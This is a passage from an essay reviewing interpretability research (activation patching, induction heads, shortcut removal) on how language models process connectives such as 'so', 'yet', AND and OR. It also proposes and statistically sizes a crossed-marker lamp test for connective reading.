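Suppose LD is −3 for the "yet" sentence and +5 for the "so" sentence, and the patch raises the "yet" sentence to +3. Then NLD is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, and the answer has changed to "able". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole sentence.

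In this example, the answer flips when NLD passes 0.375, where LD is zero. A weaker patch might score 0.25, which shows an influence even though the answer stays the same. However, a patch that damaged the model so that it gave both words the same logit would score 0.375 without carrying any information about "so". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends checking the score of each answer separately.

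### "So", "yet" and "able"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, applied this method to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to complete sentences with "able" or "unable". If "so" always went with "able", a model could succeed by learning that pairing, so the researchers added the word "not" and verbs with negative associations. The table shows the correct answers for sentences about John passing an exam and a woman joining a team.

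| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| John did not study hard | unable | able |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

The correct answer depends on the verb, the presence of "not" and the connective, and changing any one of them reverses it. If all eight combinations were equally common, a model that ignored one of the three would score 50%.

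Without worked examples, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. F1 combines the share of right cases a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The test set had only 30 items, which ChatGPT generated and the researchers checked. If 0.80 corresponds to 24 correct answers out of 30, Mistral's true success rate could be from about 63% to 90%. The researchers don't say how many items of each combination the set contained.

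They then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the input words. In Llama, "so" pushed the answer towards "able" when the verb was positive, and "yet" pushed it towards "able" when the verb was negative. If the model had simply paired "so" with "able", "so" would have pushed the answer the same way whether the verb was positive or negative. This is good evidence that the model combined the connective with the clause before it.

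### Where the connective has its effect

In Llama, patching the state at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early to middle layers but not in later ones. The pattern was reversed at the last token, where patching the complete state had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer at around layer 15. The connective's influence seems to start at its own position and reach the end of the prompt by the middle of the network.

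The earliest of these effects add little to what an ordinary word swap shows. Before the first layer, a state contains only the word and its position, so copying the state of "so" into the "yet" sentence is the same as retyping the word. Patching adds information about where the word's influence goes next.

Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers mainly pass on a decision that the model has already made. Their results at the connective fit this, but they would also fit if the relevant information had already been copied from the connective to later tokens. They also write that swapping late states at the last token cannot reverse the answer. That may be true of the output of a single attention layer, but not of the complete state, because the model calculates its answer from that state.

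The patching results cover only sentences that the model completed correctly, so they can't explain its errors.

### Worked examples may have taught a shortcut

The patching prompts contained four worked examples because early trials suggested that four gave more consistent results. In later tests, the models did best overall with no examples.

One possible reason is that Llama copied a pairing of words from its examples. All four examples in the prompt that Bhattacharyya and Wein print have a positive verb and no "not", which means "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". The examples fit this pairing as well as they fit the real rule. Llama's scores were perfect when the examples matched the question in having or lacking "not", as one would expect if it copied the pairing.

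Copying can't explain Llama's score of 0.96 without examples, but it could have contributed to the patching results. The researchers compared the network's 1,000 most influential connections with and without worked examples. About 51% were the same, but for sentences with negative verbs only 34% were the same. The examples may therefore have changed how the model reached its answers, especially where the simple pairing fails.

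### Heads that copy what came before

Researchers know a good deal about how models copy text. Each attention layer contains several units called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", an induction head makes "sat" more probable, and it can do this without using the meaning of "cat" or "sat".

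In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy single tokens and separate heads copy the meanings of whole words. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, Llama 2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words, and it paraphrased a sentence when asked to repeat it. Literal copying could explain why the models Yan and colleagues tested reproduced swapped connectives from the examples, although that study did not look inside the models.

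*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) examines induction heads in sentences with OR. The sentence "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" repeats "France" for no apparent reason, but the repetition makes sense if she might study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France.

In a sentence-completion test, 72.3% of people repeated the country when the context gave it two roles like this, compared with 28.2% when the context was a list that named it twice. Most of the language models with more than about 400 million parameters showed the same contrast.

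The researchers explain this with two mechanisms. First, the model's state for each "France" includes information about its context. When they copied the state of the "France" linked to physics into an ambiguous "France", "physics" became a more probable continuation, and copying the state of the one linked to maths did the same for "maths". Second, induction heads in Llama 2 7B attended strongly to the second "France" when repeating it made sense, but not after a plain list.

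The heads also depended on word order. They were much less active when the context had "France or Germany" and the later sentence had "Germany or ...", and models repeated the country less often. Order does not change the meaning of OR, and it had no significant effect on people, though the researchers suspect their human data were noisy. The models' apparently sensible use of OR therefore relied partly on matching the form of earlier text.

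This study provides less evidence about the word "or". Boguraev and colleagues patched country names and other repeated nouns, not the connective, and they observed the induction heads without disabling them. The plain list lacked the phrases that gave the country two roles as well as the ORs, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of OR. Replacing OR with AND in the context would help show how much the connective contributed.

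### A small circuit for "so" and "but"

A circuit is a set of connections in the network that together produce a behaviour. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for circuits that handle connectives in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. The model had to choose between two endings for a sentence. The correct ending was "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but".

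Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from the model's gradients (how much its output would change after a small change in each state). They ranked the connections by estimated effect, then patched the top ones from the original sentence into the one with the swapped connective.

About 200 connections restored around 90% of the original logit difference between the two endings. Randomly chosen sets of that size restored almost nothing. A circuit for a different task, predicting which person's name comes next, levelled off at about 50%. This suggests that much of the effect comes from general mechanisms for predicting text and that the rest is more specific to connectives.

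For "and", however, the circuit for names did about as well as the circuit for the connective, or better. Miao and Kan infer that this relation is easier to model. "And" therefore provides the weakest evidence in their study for a mechanism specific to a connective.

Their result also depends on training. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task, after which it chose correctly about 80% of the time, so the training may have created or strengthened part of the circuit. Unlike Bhattacharyya and Wein, they did not add negative verbs to reverse the answers, so a model might do well by learning that "but" often precedes bad news.

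### Testing AND and OR requires changing them

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Patching the state at the operator had almost no effect. The experiment did not test whether the models ignore AND and OR, so this result does not show that they do.

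Here is one of their pairs, with a third version added that would test the operator:

```
Original:          A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B).   C is True
Fact changed:      A is True, B is True,  C = (not A or not B).   C is False
Operator changed:  A is True, B is False, C = (not A and not B).  C is False
```

Chen and colleagues compared the first two versions, which both contain "or" but differ in a fact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching can only trace what differs between two prompts, so the near-zero effect shows that the operator's position passed on little information about that fact. Patching between the first and third versions would show where the choice between AND and OR has an effect.

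### What a causal role leaves open

If copying the state at a connective reverses the answer, the model uses something in that state. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's states, gives weaker evidence because it can detect information that the model never uses. A reversal also rules out the simplest explanation based only on position for these sentences, since "so" and "yet" occupy the same position.

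Patching does not show what the state means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch can move several correlated pieces of information at once. The state at "yet" in "John studied hard, yet" could represent a contrast with expectation, or it could represent a simple preference for the word "unable", because attention has already brought in information about studying.

Patching between sentences with different verbs could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could copy the state at "yet" from "John studied hard, yet he was" into "She breaks rules, so she was", where the correct answer is "unable". If the state represents contrast, the answer should change to "able", as in "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join". If it represents a preference for "unable", the answer should stay "unable". Bhattacharyya and Wein do not report this experiment.

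A comparison with unrelated patches would also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches randomly chosen heads to measure how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the answer. It also copies states from prompts that follow the same rule but contain different tokens, which shows whether an effect depends on particular words.

Research on negation comes closer to finding a signal that works across sentences. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". In Gemma 3 12B, negation shifted the state at the last token in a similar direction across many different questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

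A model can still give this kind of signal too little weight. When Yoon and colleagues added a negation to questions the models had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60%. The researchers traced the mechanism only in open models, because patching requires access to a model's internal states.

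## How should a test of connective reading be designed?

A test should ask about cases where AND and OR give different answers, and the worked examples should use each marker in both logical roles. The model's answers will then differ depending on whether it relies on a marker's learned meaning, a role inferred from the examples, or position alone. Yan and colleagues' swap couldn't distinguish these possibilities because the correct answers to their final problems stayed the same whatever the examples contained. The design proposed here is built from the lamp example, and its tables contain calculated scores and predictions, not experimental results.

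### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a researcher asks about an AND lamp and an OR lamp in all four switch states. A model that treats every connective as AND gets all the AND questions right. It also gets the OR questions right when both switches are up or both are down, so it scores 50% on OR and 75% overall. A model that gives the two words the same meaning can therefore appear to understand AND well and OR partially.

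The next table compares several simple strategies. The last column shows strict pair accuracy on the mixed states, where a model gets credit only if it answers both "off" for AND and "on" for OR.

| Strategy | AND (%) | OR (%) | Average (%) | Strict pairs, mixed states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the marker and the switches | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Treat every connective as AND | 100 | 50 | 75 | 0 |
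| Treat every connective as OR | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Always answer "off" | 75 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Guess | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Answer "off" for AND and "on" for OR, whatever the switches | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |

A model that ignores the marker answers "on" with the same probability p for both lamps in a strict pair. It gets both answers right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. A score reliably above 25% therefore means that the marker affected the answers.

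The last strategy gets a perfect score on strict pairs without using the switches. To detect this, half of the questions can be about lamps that work the other way round, such as one that is off if switch A is up AND switch B is up, and on otherwise. When one switch is up and the other is down, the correct answer for these lamps is "on" for AND and "off" for OR. The strategy gets all of these pairs wrong, which lowers its total to 50%, the same as the rule-only strategy in Andrieu and Sileo's test. To do better, a model has to combine the marker with the rest of the rule. A few questions with both switches up or both down can test whether it also uses the switch positions.

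### Crossing the marker with its role

The proposed prompt has eight short worked examples and two markers, M1 and M2. M1 acts as a conjunction, so the lamp is on only when both switches are up. M2 acts as a disjunction, so one switch is enough.

```
Each device is on when its rule says so and at no other time.

On if A is up M1 B is up.   A up,   B up:    on
On if A is up M2 B is up.   A up,   B down:  on
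On if A is up M1 B is up.   A up,   B down:  off
On if A is up M2 B is up.   A down, B down:  off
On if A is up M1 B is up.   A down, B up:    off
On if A is up M2 B is up.   A down, B up:    on
On if A is up M1 B is up.   A down, B down:  off
On if A is up M2 B is up.   A up,   B up:    on
```

The researcher writes AND for M1 and APPLE for M2, which makes AND a conjunction. Exchanging the two words makes AND a disjunction. The researcher then repeats both prompts with OR in place of AND, and again with BANANA in place of AND, keeping APPLE as the other word, for six prompts in total. The switch positions and answers stay in the same order throughout.

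Each prompt ends with a question about a fan that has one lever up and one down. The fan's rule contains AND, OR or BANANA, but never APPLE. The three accounts predict these answers:

| Marker | Role in the examples | Uses learned meaning | Infers role from examples | Registers position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | conjunction | off | off | same answer in all six rows |
| AND | disjunction | off | on | same answer in all six rows |
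| OR | conjunction | on | off | same answer in all six rows |
| OR | disjunction | on | on | same answer in all six rows |
| BANANA | conjunction | no help from the marker | off | same answer in all six rows |
| BANANA | disjunction | no help from the marker | on | same answer in all six rows |

The position-only prediction depends on a second marker. With only one marker, a model that ignored the connective could copy the answer from the mixed examples or choose the most common answer. With two, each mixed state appears once with "on" and once with "off", and the eight answers are evenly split. The six prompts differ only in their markers, so a model that ignores the markers should give the same answer to all six.

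A model could still find the example with the same marker and switch positions and copy its answer. Its answers would then match the fourth column even if it had not learned a rule. Questions about three levers prevent this, since none of the examples has three. With two levers up and one down, the answer is "off" for a conjunction and "on" for a disjunction. But each marker has that same answer in three of its four examples, so a model could answer correctly from the marker alone. The questions should therefore include fans that stop when the rule is met, which reverses the correct answers.

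Real models will probably fall between the columns. Here is an invented set of results, showing how often a model answers "on":

| Marker | Conjunction in examples (%) | Disjunction in examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 5 | 40 |
| OR | 60 | 95 |
| BANANA | 20 | 80 |

Changing AND to OR raises the rate by 55 points in each column. This increase measures the effect of learned meaning. Changing the role raises the rate by 35 points for the familiar words and by 60 points for BANANA. The 25-point difference is an estimate of how much the familiar meanings interfere with learning from the examples.

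When the usual meaning of AND conflicts with its role in the examples, an answer based on either one is defensible. Researchers should therefore report how often the model gives each answer rather than score one as correct. Giving the same prompts to people would show how careful readers resolve the conflict.

### Why the examples need all four switch states

Examples with only matching switches fit both AND and OR, as the first lamp prompt showed. If we add one mixed state, with A up, B down and the lamp off, the rule could still be AND or "follow switch B". The other mixed state distinguishes these two, and all four states together fit only one of the sixteen possible rules.

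*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using a machine that certain objects switch on. If two objects turn it on together, a learner can't tell whether it needs both or whether one is enough. People and six models chose which of four objects to try, then had to name the objects that worked and the rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model got both right in all 24 trials with an OR rule but in only eight of 24 with an AND rule. GPT-5 got both right in all 24 OR trials and 22 of the 24 AND trials.

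Part of this gap probably comes from the evidence the models collected, because an AND rule takes more trials to identify. Showing all four states gives both rules the same amount of evidence. But a model may still favour OR when it is unsure, which would make it seem better at learning disjunctions than conjunctions, so BANANA needs to appear in both roles.

Showing only the mixed states would cause a different problem in a prompt with one marker, because every example of a conjunction would have the answer "off". *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small models eight examples that all had the answer "cat" and then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples' answers were balanced. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight answers were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

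These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and a chat format reduced the effect in one instruction-trained model. When Liu also tried nonsense words as the answers, the models gave much of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". A test can therefore replace the connective with nonsense, but the answers should remain ordinary words.

### Baselines and replacement words

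The researcher should also ask each question without worked examples. If a model reads AND and OR correctly without examples but makes errors with them, it can interpret both words and the examples changed its behavior. Questions with the nonsense word BANANA have no correct answer without examples, but the model's answers show its default, which might be to treat any unknown word between two conditions as AND.

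Another baseline removes the rule and leaves only the lever positions, which shows whether the model tends to answer "on" or "off" regardless of the rule. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) shows why such a check is useful. It tested models on emphasis by having them choose between sentences such as "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" and "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK", where the right choice depends on the context. Larger models did slightly better than chance even without the context, so some of the sentences must have contained clues.

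Pasternak also presented each choice in both orders, because models can favour the first option. A lamp test can do the same by asking "on or off?" in half the runs and "off or on?" in the rest. In a second experiment, random strings of symbols replaced the capitals and other familiar signs of emphasis. Every model still beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. A nonsense marker therefore doesn't prevent a model from succeeding if the model can work out the marker's function.

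A drop in accuracy after a replacement can come from the new wording and not from the change in logic. Two comparisons help to separate these:

- Replacing AND with "&" keeps the meaning but changes the form. If this does as much harm as replacing AND with OR, the change of form may explain both results.
- Replacing an unrelated word, for example "lamp" with BANANA, measures the effect of a strange word somewhere else in the sentence.

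For other connectives, the test could use close synonyms, such as "thus" for "therefore". These would avoid reversing the meaning, as the same-class replacements in *Where Reasoning Breaks* could do.

The replacement should also have the same number of tokens as the original, so that a longer prompt doesn't add to the difficulty. Liu used "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" because each was one token for all the models tested. Rotating several such words, instead of using only BANANA, keeps the results from depending on any one word's associations.

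### Checking the correct answers

A short program can calculate the answer for every combination of switches and rules. Longer problems need a solver, as in Thatikonda and colleagues' edits. A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a conclusion is false, so Andrieu and Sileo labelled a statement invalid only if a prover confirmed that it could fail, and they discarded candidates if the provers ran out of time.

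The English also has to match the formula. "The lamp lights if both switches are up" leaves open whether it could light for another reason, so the prompt above says "at no other time". The inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" both give "on" when exactly one of two levers is up, so the difference between them doesn't affect the main questions. They differ when two of three levers are up, so the examples need to make the inclusive reading clear, which they can do by showing an OR lamp that is on with both switches up.

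### Could a model answer without the connective?

Some tests can be solved without the words they are supposed to test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) investigated this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* using natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They removed whole classes of words from the problems, then gave the altered problems to eight large language models and to smaller models trained for the task.

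Most of the comparison concerns two collections of problems, MNLI and ANLI. People wrote the MNLI hypotheses to fit each of the three labels and the ANLI hypotheses to fool strong models.

Models start from different scores, so the researchers measured how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

```
R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance)
```

For example, the small model RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% with all nouns removed. Guessing among three labels would score 33.3%, so R, the share of above-chance accuracy the model kept, is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%. Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83%, which is too high because both scores include correct guesses.

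With the nouns removed, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference; for example, OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

Raw accuracy would have been misleading for some models. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI problems, up from 52% with the full text. This bias hid some of what the model could still infer.

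Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this with centred accuracy. For each type of removal, they averaged a model's scores for each answer across all problems, then subtracted that average from the answer's score on each problem and chose the answer with the highest result. Suppose a model's average scores in the lamp test are 2.0 for "on" and 0.5 for "off". On one question, it gives "on" 1.6 and "off" 0.9. The raw answer is "on", but "on" is 0.4 below its average and "off" is 0.4 above, so the centred answer is "off". Centring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

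Centring doesn't use the correct answers, but it works best when they are balanced. If 90% of the lamps were on, a high average score for "on" would partly reflect correct answers, and subtracting it could introduce errors. The lamp test avoids this by making "on" and "off" equally common. Centring also requires the model's score for each possible answer, which some companies don't provide.

The models might have kept so much of their accuracy on MNLI because they had memorised the problems, or because the remaining words contained clues. Several results point to clues. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 54.3% of MNLI right, but no more than 43.1% of any part of ANLI. Words such as "not" and "never" are known clues to contradiction in MNLI. The researchers also searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model and found text from the premises of 21% of MNLI problems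 and more than 70% of those in two of ANLI's three parts, yet the models did much worse on ANLI.

The best evidence comes from 368 new problems. Their premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have been trained on it. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of the problems, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid the known clues. The researchers kept only the problems where volunteers' labels matched the intended ones. The final set has 168 problems in MNLI style, 148 written to avoid the clues, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

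The table shows the range of R across models for the first two groups.

| Words removed | MNLI style (%) | Without known clues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style problems when the nouns were removed. This advantage reversed for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, which removed small words such as "not". Memorisation can't explain an advantage on new problems, and the reversal is hard to explain unless the small words had been providing clues. The two groups of problems also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most problems had only one human label. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't easily explain the reversal.

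When nothing was removed, the models still got 93% to 98% of the problems without clues right. They could draw the inferences, even though they could often answer MNLI problems correctly without doing so. A high score after removal therefore depends on the problems as much as on the model, and so does accuracy that persists when AND is changed to BANANA.

Four of the models were also tested with conjunctions such as "and" and "or" removed. They kept 98% to 99% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 94% to 100% on ANLI. Many of the problems may contain no conjunction, or none that affects the answer. A good score on either dataset is therefore very little evidence that a model reads AND and OR.

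Background knowledge can have the same effect as a clue. On a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Arbitrary rules about invented devices reduce this risk, and the devices should be new so that models can't have seen the items in training.

In the lamp test, the equivalent check is to delete the marker from the question. The AND and OR versions are then identical, so strict pair accuracy on mixed states should be no higher than 25%, apart from chance variation. If it is clearly higher, the versions must differ in some other way. For example, all the AND questions might be about lamps and all the OR questions about fans.

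### How many runs?

Repeated runs show how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, two independent runs will disagree on 18% of the items on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Thatikonda and colleagues reported a slightly lower flip rate for Gemma3-27B after one edit.

More runs per question also make smaller effects detectable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with 198 questions and two models of varying reliability. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 percentage points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, even unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, because they can't remove the variation between questions. After a handful of runs, adding questions usually helps more than adding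 runs.

Miller advises against removing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower setting. A model that answers "on" 60% of the time would answer "on" every time at temperature zero, so a slight preference would look like certainty. When the model answers directly, a researcher can instead use the probabilities of "on" and "off", which a single run provides.

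Repeated runs also help to interpret a rate near 50% when the examples use AND to mean OR. The model's answer to each item may vary from run to run, or it may consistently follow the examples on half of the items and the usual meaning on the rest. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* found a nearly even split when small models were given reversed labels, but an overall rate can't distinguish these two possibilities.

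### How many items?

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether BANANA's role in the examples affects the answers. Each item appears twice, once with BANANA as a conjunction and once as a disjunction. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for a similar comparison, pairs with the same result in both conditions carry no information about which condition has the higher rate. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how often the two answers differ:

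```
n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

d = share of pairs with different answers
δ = difference to detect, as a proportion
```

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the answers differ in 30% of pairs and the researcher wants to detect a 10-point difference in the rate of "on", n is 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 228 pairs. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 51 pairs, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 934.

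Sample-size calculators can greatly underestimate the number of items needed if the user applies them incorrectly to paired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. The correct number of items is 1,028, but three common formulas and tools lead to 515 if the user multiplies their figure for independent groups by one minus the correlation, because that adjustment leaves out half of the variation.

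Some questions in the crossed design need more items than this. To find out whether the role matters more for BANANA than for AND, a researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and similar in size, detecting a 10-point gap between the two effects takes about twice as many items, or 455, and detecting a 5-point gap takes nearly 1,900.

Items based on the same device are not fully independent either. Suppose the 228 pairs come from 57 devices, with four pairs each, and results for the same device have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 91 independent pairs. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. A test is better if it uses many devices instead of rewording a few, and if it includes rules with three or four conditions, so that the result doesn't depend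 on one small logical problem.

The usual error bars are also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred items. For a small paired test, the researcher can instead count the pairs whose answers differ and calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 12 of 15 differing pairs change in the predicted direction, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time.

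### Reasoning mode on and off

A test should give each model the same prompts with reasoning mode on and off, where the model allows both. Results without reasoning can seriously underestimate a model's ability, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Flash on modal logic. They are still needed because testing only with reasoning can hide a failure that matters whenever people use the model for quick answers.

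Reasoning may also change the pattern of results. With nouns removed, Grok 4.7, the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasoned before answering, kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Every other system kept a much larger share on MNLI than on ANLI. This is only one model, tested on 400 problems from each collection and without centring, so the difference may not hold for reasoning models in general.

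Comparisons between companies are less informative because "high" reasoning effort can mean different things for different models, so Andrieu and Sileo compared reasoning settings only within a model. Researchers should also report how often the output contains no readable answer, since a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning hasn't necessarily misread the connective.

### Extending the design to BECAUSE and ALTHOUGH

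The same crossing works for Brubaker and colleagues' sentences about wugs. The examples would use each of the markers BECAUSE, ALTHOUGH and BANANA either to give a reason or to concede an obstacle. BANANA gives a reason if the examples pair "BANANA I love fruits, I prefer wugs to daxes" with the conclusion that wugs are fruits, and concedes an obstacle if they pair it with the conclusion that wugs are not fruits. Examples with "hate" instead of "love" would have the opposite answers.

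One advantage of these examples over the lamp examples is that each marker appears with "yes" and "no" equally often, so a model can't succeed by linking a marker to its most common answer. But a speaker can cancel these inferences, so human readers would have to supply the labels, and the test should leave out any sentence they disagree on.
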